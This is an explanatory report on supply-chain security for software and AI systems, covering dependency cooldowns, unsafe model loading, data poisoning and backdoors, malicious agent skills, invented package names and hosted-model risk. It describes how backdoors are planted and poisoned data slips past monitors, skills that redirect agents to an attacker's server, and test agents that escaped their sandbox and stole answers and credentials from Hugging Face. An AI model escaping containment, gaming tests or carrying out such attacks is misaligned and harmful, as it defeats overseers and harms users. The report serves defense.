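New releases also repair flaws, some of which attackers may already be exploiting. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the number of flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck found that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws. That would still be about 1,400 flaws, and users often can't tell in advance which ones will be exploited.

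The usual compromise is to delay ordinary updates but let security fixes through immediately, as Dependabot does. This works when someone has published an advisory that links the release to a flaw. If a maintainer fixes a flaw without announcing it, the fix waits like any other update. *dependency cooldown considered harmful* describes another way the exception can fail, using a Python project whose installer applies a cooldown but whose vulnerability scanner doesn't. When a maintainer fixes a flaw on the day it is announced, the scanner stops the build because the project uses the vulnerable version, but the installer won't download the fixed one. Someone has to override the cooldown by hand, which is easy for one project but slow for hundreds.

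Delays can also add up along a chain of dependencies. If a fix had to pass through five levels, as with Log4j, and the maintainers at each level waited three days, the last user would get it 15 days late. Exempting security fixes from the wait might speed up only the first step, because the later releases that pass the fix along may have no advisory of their own.

### How long to wait

The evidence for specific cooldown lengths comes mostly from past attacks. The software developer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of opportunity of less than a week, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026). GitHub bases its three-day cooldown on a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, most of which a cooldown could have blocked. Datadog calculates that 12 hours would have been enough to block the axios and s1ngularity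 npm attacks, though it recommends a week.

These figures suggest that the first day or two of waiting brings most of the benefit. After that, each extra day blocks fewer attacks but delays unannounced fixes just as much. Waiting longer than 12 hours still seems sensible, if only because fewer people look for malware at weekends.

All of these samples make cooldowns look better than they are, because they include only discovered and widely reported attacks. The XZ backdoor took about five weeks to discover, so a cooldown of three or seven days would not have helped. The slow release cycle of the major Linux distributions did help, because most servers run versions that take in new software only after months of testing.

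*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) is the closest so far to a comparison of how well different cooldown lengths work, though it examines which lengths projects choose rather than their effects. Of 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, 135 had switched on its cooldown by the end of April 2026, before it became the default. Where projects had set a general delay, 64% of the settings were seven days. No project gave up cooldowns altogether, and when maintainers removed one, it was usually because it had stopped Dependabot from working. But 43 of the 135 projects had added the cooldown in response to a warning from an automated security checker, so adoption partly reflects that tool's advice. Tanaka and colleagues stress that their results don't show that either three or seven days is best.

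### If everyone waits

Critics objected to cooldowns early on. *on dependency cooldowns* (2025) acknowledges that they are easy but questions whether they are a real solution to malicious dependencies. A common objection is that cooldowns work only while other people install new releases and discover the malware. If everyone waited three days, people would discover the malware three days later and nobody would be safer.

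The usual reply is that security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear, without waiting out a cooldown. Socket's scanner flagged the malicious axios release within six minutes. If everyone used a three-day cooldown, scanners and researchers would have that long to find malware before it reached anyone, whereas with LiteLLM they had no head start.

But the LiteLLM incident is also the best evidence for the objection. A user noticed the malware because it crashed their machine. PyPI received 13 reports, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Freund also discovered the XZ back door by using the affected software. Malware that causes no noticeable problems and that scanners miss could remain undetected beyond any short cooldown. Datadog expects attackers to adapt by delaying when their code runs.

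Some people will always install early, because they test new software, need a particular fix or have never heard of cooldowns. The objection is therefore right that cooldowns rely partly on other people's exposure, but that doesn't mean they would stop working. It would be fairer to have volunteers try new releases on machines that hold no valuable credentials. A commercial supplier can do something similar by releasing an update in stages, but an unpaid developer who publishes on npm usually can't choose who installs a new release first.

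### Who does the vetting

Someone has to read suspicious code, investigate false alarms and review updates. Przymus and Durieux point out that many essential projects depend on unpaid maintainers who have full-time jobs and often continue out of a sense of duty after losing their enthusiasm. XZ appealed to the attacker partly for this reason. It had one maintainer and a small community, with around ten active people in its chat channel, so a stranger could easily find ways to help and hardly anyone was available to check the work.

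Registries are short of people as well. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies on outside researchers to scan them and report malware. Even its automatic quarantine of Telnyx depended on trusted reporters finding the malware first. Two security specialists wrote PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx, and their jobs depend on funding from Alpha-Omega, a project that pays for open-source security work.

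Paying maintainers would give them time to review changes and respond to reports, and might make them less dependent on strangers who offer to help. But XZ's maintainer still wouldn't have known who the stranger was. A second paid reviewer with no connection to the project might have questioned the test files, or the difference between the archive and the repository. Few small projects can afford one, and the companies that use their software seldom have a contract requiring them to pay. After the attack, XZ gained a second maintainer, a long-standing contributor who also works on the Gentoo Linux distribution.

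## AI models and datasets as components

A reviewer with enough time could have unpacked XZ's odd test files and found the malicious code. Nobody can review a model's weights this way, because a reviewer can't work out from the numbers how the model will respond to every question.

Rebuilding a model isn't a reliable check either. A careful user can rebuild an ordinary program from its source and compare the two files, but training a model twice on the same data normally produces different weights. One reason is that computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. A machine that kept only three significant digits would get 1,000 if it added 4 to 1,000 twice, but 1,010 if it added the two 4s together first. Training spreads such sums over many processors that finish in varying order, and the tiny differences grow over millions of steps.

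In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) conclude that a hash can be used to authenticate a model file but not to determine how its producer made it. An intruder in the producer's training cluster could have altered the model before anyone computed the hash. Retraining the model on clean machines would give a different hash even without an intruder, so a mismatch would not be evidence of tampering.

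### Four gaps in the AI supply chain

Cesarano and Monperrus also measured how much software surrounds a model. They listed the jobs that an AI system involves, from collecting data to serving answers, and chose 48 open-source projects that together do all of them and have documented production use. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 transitive packages. The total is about 392 million lines of code. The 48 projects themselves contain 83 million of those lines, so there are nearly four lines of dependency code for each line of their own. Few companies would run all 48 projects, but the count also leaves out graphics drivers and the indirect dependencies of projects written in C and C++.

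Inventories, signatures and cooldowns all apply to this code, but problems arise with the models and data it handles. Cesarano and Monperrus find that AI systems lack four properties for these components.

A model is verifiable if an outsider can confirm that it is what its producer claims. If an intruder altered a model inside the training cluster, an outsider could not detect the change from the model's signature or provenance attestation, because both would still be valid.

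Versioning lets an operator lock a set of parts that work together and return to it later. Suppose the booking assistant looks up answers in the hospital's documents. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, and a search index stores the lists. If the company updates the embedding model but keeps the old index, the assistant compares numbers from two models and finds the wrong passages. No lockfile records that the model and the index belong together, so the company gets no error message.

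Observability means that an operator can notice a change in behavior and trace it to a cause. Ordinary software often crashes when its parts are incompatible, but an AI system usually keeps giving plausible answers. In one of Cesarano and Monperrus's examples, an assistant's answers get worse after three changes within two weeks: a rebuilt index, a stricter output filter and edited instructions. Response times and error rates stay normal, so the team may learn of the problem only from complaints, and then it can't tell which change to reverse. Tagging each answer with the version of every part that produced it would help the team trace the cause.

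A model is traceable if someone can list everything it came from and everything derived from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images with captions. Developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing those models where feasible, but no record listed every model trained on the dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus partly blame poor traceability on SLSA and in-toto, which they say can represent only products with a single parent. This seems overstated, since an SLSA attestation can already list many inputs. A bigger obstacle, which they also mention, is that companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep their inputs secret.

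### Code that runs when a model loads

A malicious model file can run malware on the computer that opens it, regardless of what answers the model would give. Many models are saved in pickle, Python's format for storing a program's objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding those objects, and the instructions can run other code, so loading the model can give an attacker control of the computer. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed in February 2024 that about 100 models on Hugging Face contained malicious code of this kind.

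Safer formats remove this danger from the weights. The best known, safetensors, stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so it contains no code to run. But models also come with settings files and sometimes their own code. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites research on malicious settings files that run code during loading even when the weights are unaltered. A company therefore has to restrict custom code as well as file formats.

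Hugging Face also scans the models it hosts, partly with tools from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. By April 2025 Protect AI had run four million scans across 1.4 million repositories, but attackers can evade such tools. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which disguised pickle code escaped current detectors, including the free scanner PickleScan. JFrog reported three previously unknown flaws in PickleScan in 2025. Nguyen and colleagues also examined 24 models derived from one popular flagged model and found that Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of them. The overall miss rate is hard to establish because someone has to find the missed files by another method. Refusing to load any pickle files is therefore stronger protection than a clean scan.

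Even a correct warning may not reach the people who need it. Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI had flagged by January 2026 and found 3,757 of them in the code of 5,040 repositories. A flag marks a possible threat but doesn't prove malice. The most frequently mentioned model, for example, is a dummy that Hugging Face itself provides for tests.

The researchers then examined how developers load flagged models in 1,156 non-test Python files. In five widely used software libraries, they found 553 loading operations that matched the flaw for which Protect AI had flagged the model. Of these, 533 involved unsafe formats such as pickle. In 272 of those cases, the developer used a function with no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer omitted or disabled an available one. These figures may overstate the danger, because newer versions of PyTorch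 turn its safeguard on by default. Still, the researchers found no check of a model's hash or origin in any of the recurring code patterns.

The same three researchers had earlier analyzed 753 security discussions among AI developers in *What Can We Learn From Developer-Reported Security Issues and Solutions of AI Projects?* Unsafe loading was among the most frequent problems and has known remedies, but developers often found no concrete fix for problems with model behavior or data.

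### Poisoned data and backdoors

A model stored in a safe file format can still have been trained to behave harmfully. Poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker who has the weights can get the same effect by training the model further. Either method may create a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as a particular phrase. The booking assistant might answer every test question properly and reveal another patient's appointments only when a message contains the trigger phrase.

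An attacker may need surprisingly few examples to plant a backdoor in a model. In 2025 Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough regardless of the amount of clean data, according to the summary in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). A larger training set therefore offers no protection, whereas it would offer some if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the data. Getting documents into a training set can also be cheap. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that poisoning a dataset collected from the web was practical for $60.

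Some poisoning is harder. Clarke and colleagues cite experiments on preference data (people's rankings of a model's answers) in which poisoning less than about 5% of the examples failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every request. The largest models today also have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the 2025 experiments don't establish whether 250 documents would be enough to poison them.

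Removing a backdoor is difficult for someone who doesn't know the trigger. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction based on general questions, which Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoors, worked no better than a random one. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. This was a small test of one technique, so others may do better.

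More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means someone has altered the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Most of the uploaders are individuals. Since an abliterated model is supposed to differ from the original, a user who compares the two files can't conclude anything from a difference.

### Screening the training data

Developers try to stop poisoning before it affects a model by screening training data for suspicious content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this defense against a determined attacker. They asked a Claude model to produce training examples that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in harmful ways its developers don't want. The examples also had to pass a monitor similar to the ones Anthropic uses in production.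 Claude could practice against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the harmful behavior in fiction and role-play.

The test favored the attacker, because an outsider normally can't make repeated attempts against a company's private monitor, and Anthropic has other defenses. But an attacker can practice this way against any screening tool that is free to download, and a small company would probably use one of those.

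Training a test model on a doubtful dataset and watching for bad effects can also fail to detect poisoning. Clarke and colleagues show that poisoned data that does almost nothing by itself can create a backdoor once someone mixes it with clean data. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A fresh copy of the same model trained on these examples never answered in German.

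The researchers next added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture gave German answers to 72% of questions that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned someone else or nobody. Longer training was not the cause, because a copy trained for just as many steps on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone still gave no German answers.

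The explanation that Clarke and colleagues propose rests on what the training process can tell apart. In the poisoned examples, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the traces of the German-speaking model. Training tends to settle on the task. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German never shows. The clean examples contain the same task without those traces, which leaves the name as the only explanation. A simplified formula expresses this:

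L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here L is the share of the trait that the model shows on ordinary questions with the trigger, p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated to the task, L stays at 3%. These results match the experiment, but the researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the match is not strong evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why another model, Gemma, learned to answer in German from a large amount of poisoned data alone.

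Number lists written by one model can pass its traits to another only if both models start from the same weights. Other narrow training data can change a model's broader behaviour without this condition. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to use obsolete 19th-century bird names for a user named Michael. The model then answered other questions like a person of that century 8.1% of the time, and adding examples with current bird names for other users raised this to 71.9%.

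The effect was smaller with harmful behavior. The poisoned examples came with an instruction that openly asked the model to game its tests. Some developers use this technique in the hope that the model won't cheat without the instruction. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that instruction, close to the 4.3% rate before this training. With clean examples added, the rate reached 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate stayed near the original level.

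The researchers used small models and poisoned data they built themselves, and they did not test pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Even so, the results mean that a buyer can't rule out a backdoor by testing the dataset on its own. The buyer has to test the model trained on the final mixture, and that test may also miss the backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger. Testing instructions similar to the trigger can help a little, since one such instruction produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, twice the untrained model's rate. Clarke and colleagues warn that developers could create such backdoors by accident when they combine answers from several specialized models, one of which has an unwanted trait.

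Google DeepMind researchers Engels and Nanda (2026) describe a related problem with Google's Gemini in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*. They studied unwanted traits that came from examples written by an earlier model, including confusion about the date and a readiness to blackmail in a contrived test. Dropping a small set of prompts and their answers from the training data removed neither trait, but having a different model answer the same prompts removed both. For a buyer, the model that wrote a dataset is therefore an important part of its provenance, even when every example looks harmless.

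### From a base model to its descendants

Developers rarely use a downloaded model unchanged. They fine-tune it, or train it further for a particular task. They may also merge it with other models by averaging the weights, or compress it by storing each weight less precisely so it runs on cheaper machines. Each step produces a new file with a new hash, and a warning attached to the original doesn't automatically carry over to it.

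Nguyen and colleagues traced fine-tuned models through the tags in which Hugging Face uploaders name the base model. Of the 16,977 models that scanners had flagged, 136 had served as bases for 419 fine-tuned models, which users had downloaded 22,963 times. Scanners had also flagged 43 of these fine-tuned models. Four of the base models accounted for 206 of the 419, nearly half.

The tags don't show what a child has inherited. Malicious loading code is separate from the weights, so fine-tuning doesn't necessarily copy it into the child's file. But it can run on the computer of whoever does the fine-tuning, because they have to load the parent first. Children also tend to keep the parent's file format. One flagged model, which classifies text as positive or negative, has more than 655,000 downloads and 24 children, only four of which have moved to safetensors. Since most of the 24 were unscanned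 and uploaders don't always fill in the tags, the count of 43 flagged children is probably too low.

A learned backdoor is stored in a model's weights, so any model built from those weights starts out with it. Fine-tuning may hide the behavior without removing it. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which further training on helpful and harmless examples suppressed a model's misalignment on ordinary prompts, but it returned when a prompt resembled the original training data.

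Nguyen and colleagues did not count merged or compressed models separately, so there is less evidence about them. A merged model takes something from every parent, so a buyer has to investigate all of them. Compression should preserve most of a model's behavior, including unwanted behavior. Cesarano and Monperrus note that it can also change a model's accuracy, and that people often keep the original's name for the compressed version. Test results for the original may therefore not apply to the version in use.

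### Signing models and attesting training

A publisher can sign a model file the way it signs a software package. The signature should cover the settings and any code as well as the weights, since attackers can use any of these. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose that publishers also use Sigstore to sign claims about the model, written in the in-toto format and tied to the file's hash. Training claims would identify the data, code, software environment, settings and hardware used. Release claims would cover the model's file format, any custom code, scan and test results, and the permissions it needs to run.

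The buyer would check these claims at a gate before the model entered its systems. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded, and the gate quarantines it until someone converts it to an allowed format or supplies the missing evidence. The proposal has no test results yet and depends on publishers taking part. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that found provenance information on Hugging Face to be widely incomplete and rarely signed.

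A publisher could still sign a false claim, for example by listing clean datasets and training on others. Trusted hardware could make this harder. Some processors have a protected area that even the machine's operator can't read or change, and they can use a key built into the chip to sign a record of the program that ran there. If the record included the hashes of the dataset and the finished weights, a buyer would have evidence that the program produced those weights from that dataset. The buyer would have to trust the chip's maker, but not the publisher's word.

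Cesarano and Monperrus consider this promising but say it doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. For now, they recommend separating out the steps that repeat exactly. Preparing the data, converting the file and compressing the weights should give the same result each time, so an outsider can redo them and compare hashes. For example, the booking company could compress the original model itself instead of trusting a stranger's compressed copy. Only the training step would then need a special attestation. Another idea is to repeat the training and check whether the result falls within the normal range of variation, although a model with a subtle backdoor might too.

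None of these records shows how a model will behave. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that subtle backdoors can get past their gate. If a supplier used trusted hardware to train a model on Clarke and colleagues' mixture of number lists, every hash and signature would be correct, but the model would still answer Michael in German.

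## AI agents, their tools and hosted models as dependencies

A model that answers Michael in German does little harm by itself, but an agent acts on whatever its model produces. An agent also picks some of its own dependencies while running. With ordinary software, a person chooses each direct dependency before release, and a lockfile or SBOM can record the choice. The booking assistant may choose among several tools each time a patient writes, and the coding agent the company's programmers use may install a package nobody on the team has heard of.

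### Skills and tool servers

A skill is an add-on, usually from a third party, that gives an agent a new ability, such as searching the web. It may consist of written instructions, code or both. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions to call, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools and data. In *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, Bhardwaj (2026) points out that an MCP server declares each function's inputs and outputs but not the access it needs. A server that offers a file search could also run arbitrary commands, and the protocol would not reveal it.

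Like a package, a skill can contain malicious code. Its text can also do harm, because the model may follow the instructions it reads. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that made agents send certain financial queries through the attacker's server, which exposed users' portfolio identifiers and any log-in tokens sent with them. A scanner that looks only for dangerous code could easily miss such a skill. ChainDrop exploited a related weakness by planting commands in a coding agent's settings.

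In late January 2026, attackers began uploading hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. The skills, part of a campaign known as ClawHavoc, installed a program that steals credentials. According to Bhardwaj, publishers did not have to submit a skill for review, sign it or declare what access it needed, and an installed skill ran with all of the agent's privileges.

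### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious vary about a hundredfold. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a statement by Cisco that ClawHavoc's more than 800 skills made up roughly 20% of ClawHub. Koi Security counted a similar number when the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, which gives a share of less than 8%. Two larger studies, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) and *MalSkills* (2026), found far lower shares.

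| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, first count | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi Security, mid-February 2026 | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | Under 8% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 in two public registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 in seven registries | 400 | About 0.3% |

The high figures describe one marketplace during an attack, while the low ones cover much larger collections and include only skills that researchers confirmed as malicious, so they are minimums. In one registry, for example, *Do Not Mention This to the User* found 814 suspicious skills among 25,187 but confirmed only 21. Counts also depend on how researchers treat copies. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, and counted a skill again if someone had republished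 it under another name.

Most of the malicious skills are fairly crude. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 from ClawHub and found that 86.3% contained instructions for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Most came from a few large campaigns and delivered ordinary malware. A rule against installing anything from outside the registry would have stopped many of them, though attackers would probably adapt.

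The registries' own scanners have missed many malicious skills. *MalSkills* confirmed 400, of which 262 were in three registries that already had security checks. The paper's tool had flagged 620 skills, so about a third of its warnings were false.

Skills written without malicious intent can still be dangerous. Bhardwaj cites a study that scanned 42,447 skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, using a tool whose warnings were correct about 87% of the time. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) argues that researchers should measure a skill's permissions separately from its author's intent. A well-meant calendar skill that can run any command on the machine gives an attacker a great deal of power if a patient's message can cause the agent to misuse it.

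### What formal analysis can guarantee

A scanner looks for signs of an attack, so a clean result doesn't prove that a skill is safe. Formal analysis tries to prove a narrower claim that holds for every possible run. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, compares the access a skill declares with the access its code could use, on a scale from none through read and write to full control. It deliberately overestimates what the code might do, so if the estimate stays within the declared access, the skill cannot exceed that access.

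This guarantee holds only for the kinds of behavior that the analysis represents. A related proof that a skill cannot gain extra access while running assumes that the environment gives code no other way to get that access. Neither proof shows that the declared access is reasonable. A skill that declares access to read files and use the network can steal files without exceeding its declaration. Code analysis also can't predict how a model will respond to a sentence in the skill's instructions.

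Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It flagged none of the safe skills and missed 20 of the 270 malicious ones, for an F1 score of 96.15%. But the part of the analysis that traces how data moves through a skill detected nothing that simple pattern matching had not already found, so the test is better evidence for pattern matching on known attacks than for any extra protection from the formal method.

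### Package names that coding models invent

Coding models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can prompt a model, collect the names it makes up and register malicious packages under them. Anyone who follows a model's recommendation to install one of those packages then installs the malware.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and checked the package names in their answers against npm and PyPI. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist at the time, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one. A 2024 study using the same questions found averages of 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have therefore hardly improved,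 but DeepSeek's open model has caught up with the commercial ones. Churilov collected the answers in April 2026, so newer models may differ.

Small models that people run on their own computers can produce nonexistent package names much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 39% of the package names from a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did not exist. For a 6.7-billion-parameter version, the share ranged from 10% in JavaScript to 45% in Rust.

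Attackers have made little use of invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 names invented by the models Churilov tested, someone registered 25, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers and defenders also reserve such names. A list of the names that all five models invented was accidentally public for those six months. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was small and could have detected only a rise from about 1% to more than 10%. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

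Checking that a package exists before installing it is not enough, because an attacker's package exists too. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small local models were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages that occupied the name or resembled a real one. The study added a second check, let the model try again and passed remaining failures to another model. This produced code without invented names for 76% of 300 prompts, some of which were designed to bait the models.

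A programmer may notice an unfamiliar package name, but an agent that can install packages may install that one before anyone checks it. An agent could also make fewer mistakes by looking packages up first, but Churilov did not test this. A cooldown on new packages is only partial protection, because an attacker can register a name weeks before anyone tries to install it.

### A model that its provider can change or withdraw

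The booking company can keep its own copy of a package in case the registry removes it. It has no copy of a hosted model, and the provider can replace the model, change the filters around it or stop offering it.

A provider may replace a model without the customer noticing. Some providers offer a model under an alias, a general name that they can point to a different model at any time. During Churilov's tests, DeepSeek's alias was supposed to point to version V3.2, but the service's responses in the same period listed a V4 model. Churilov therefore can't be sure which model produced all of the answers. The booking company could be similarly unsure which model it tested for safety last month.

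The usual remedy is version pinning, which means requesting one exact version, as a lockfile does for packages. Two of the five models that Churilov tested had dates in their names, which makes pinning easier. But the customer still relies on the provider to serve the right version. Customers could detect some changes by recording the model name returned with each answer and repeating a fixed set of test questions.

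A pinned model can also behave differently if the provider changes the filters around it. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reports that Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and that nothing suggested malice or negligence. Pinning also stops working when the provider retires the version. Customers then have to move to another model by the provider's deadline and retest their prompts and tools.

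A second provider can take over during an outage or after a model is retired, but this helps less if both models make the same mistakes. The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented package names in common. These were less than 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five models, although the registries' rules block some of these names.

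Choosing a model from a different company doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap in invented package names. Anthropic's two models shared 18% of all the names that either invented, compared with 34% for DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same errors from similar public text. These figures cover only invented package names, so they don't show how often two models would both misread a patient's request. Estimating how many applications would fail together would also require knowing how many use each model, but providers mostly keep their customer lists private.

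### The break-in at Hugging Face

Anyone who downloads models from Hugging Face depends on the hub's security. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hub. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off. The agents left their isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software. OpenAI (2026) says the agents were looking for the answers to the test and took them from Hugging Face's production database.

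Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had broken into its systems. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine for processing datasets. From there the agents stole credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company was still investigating whether they had reached partner or customer data.

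Hugging Face verified that its published packages and container images were clean. For public models and datasets, it said only that it had found no evidence of tampering. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity, which was sensible because a thief with the right token could upload an altered model under a trusted name. A company that had recorded the hashes of its models before the break-in could check for changes itself, while others had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

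The incident also showed why a fallback model can be useful. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack logs with commercial hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends having such a model tested and ready before an emergency.

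OpenAI called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". It reported the software flaw to the vendor and tightened its controls, which slowed its research somewhat. On July 28 it added that the agents had also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. In a later technical report, OpenAI said that its production safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. Those safeguards were not in use during the test, so the break-in is not evidence for or against this claim.

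### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, has treated a model's maker as a supply-chain risk. It used Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3.

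A Pentagon memo argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations, and that the model could contain hidden biases or back doors. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, similarly argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a critical system will work when the military needs it.

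Anthropic replied that its limits are only contractual. It presented evidence that it hands over a finished model and then cannot alter it, shut it down or see the military's prompts. Any new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers before it goes into use. The government did not rebut this evidence. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for public criticism. The court noted the government's concession that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left the claim that the government could not trust Anthropic.

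The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continued use of Claude was a national-security risk. At an earlier hearing, the same two judges had stressed that such models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

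The two rulings are hard to reconcile, but both can stand because they concern different laws. Axios expected the government to appeal the California decision (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favored the government since 2018.

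Part of the Pentagon's argument applies to any buyer. A supplier can't change weights it no longer controls, but it trains the next version, which could include a backdoor that tests miss. If the supplier also hosts the model, it can change the service at any time. Every model supplier poses these risks, so they can't justify excluding one and keeping its competitors. Excluding one requires evidence about that particular supplier, and the two courts disagreed about whether the government had enough.

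The dispute also showed how quickly a model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its performance. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access within four days. On March 2, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that would have been easier before the order. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

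### Limiting what an agent can reach

A company can restrict its agents to an approved list of packages, skills and tool servers. This blocks an invented package name even if an attacker has registered it. It would also have kept out ClawHavoc's skills, unless a reviewer had approved one by mistake. The list should fix the exact version of each item, because an approved tool can change later. Bhardwaj describes MCPShield, which detects such changes by recording hashes of tool servers' settings. An approved list makes an agent less flexible, and the items on it still need vetting.

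Narrow permissions limit the damage when vetting fails. If the booking assistant can read only one patient's appointments at a time, a malicious skill can't make it copy the whole database. Many agents have much broader powers. In an inventory study of 13 open-source agents, Dutta and Moharir found that seven combined high autonomy with powerful tools. Methods that only try to recognize bad behavior are a weak substitute for narrow permissions. ToolShield, one such method that Bhardwaj reviews, reduced the success rate of attacks by 30%, so most attacks that had worked before still worked.

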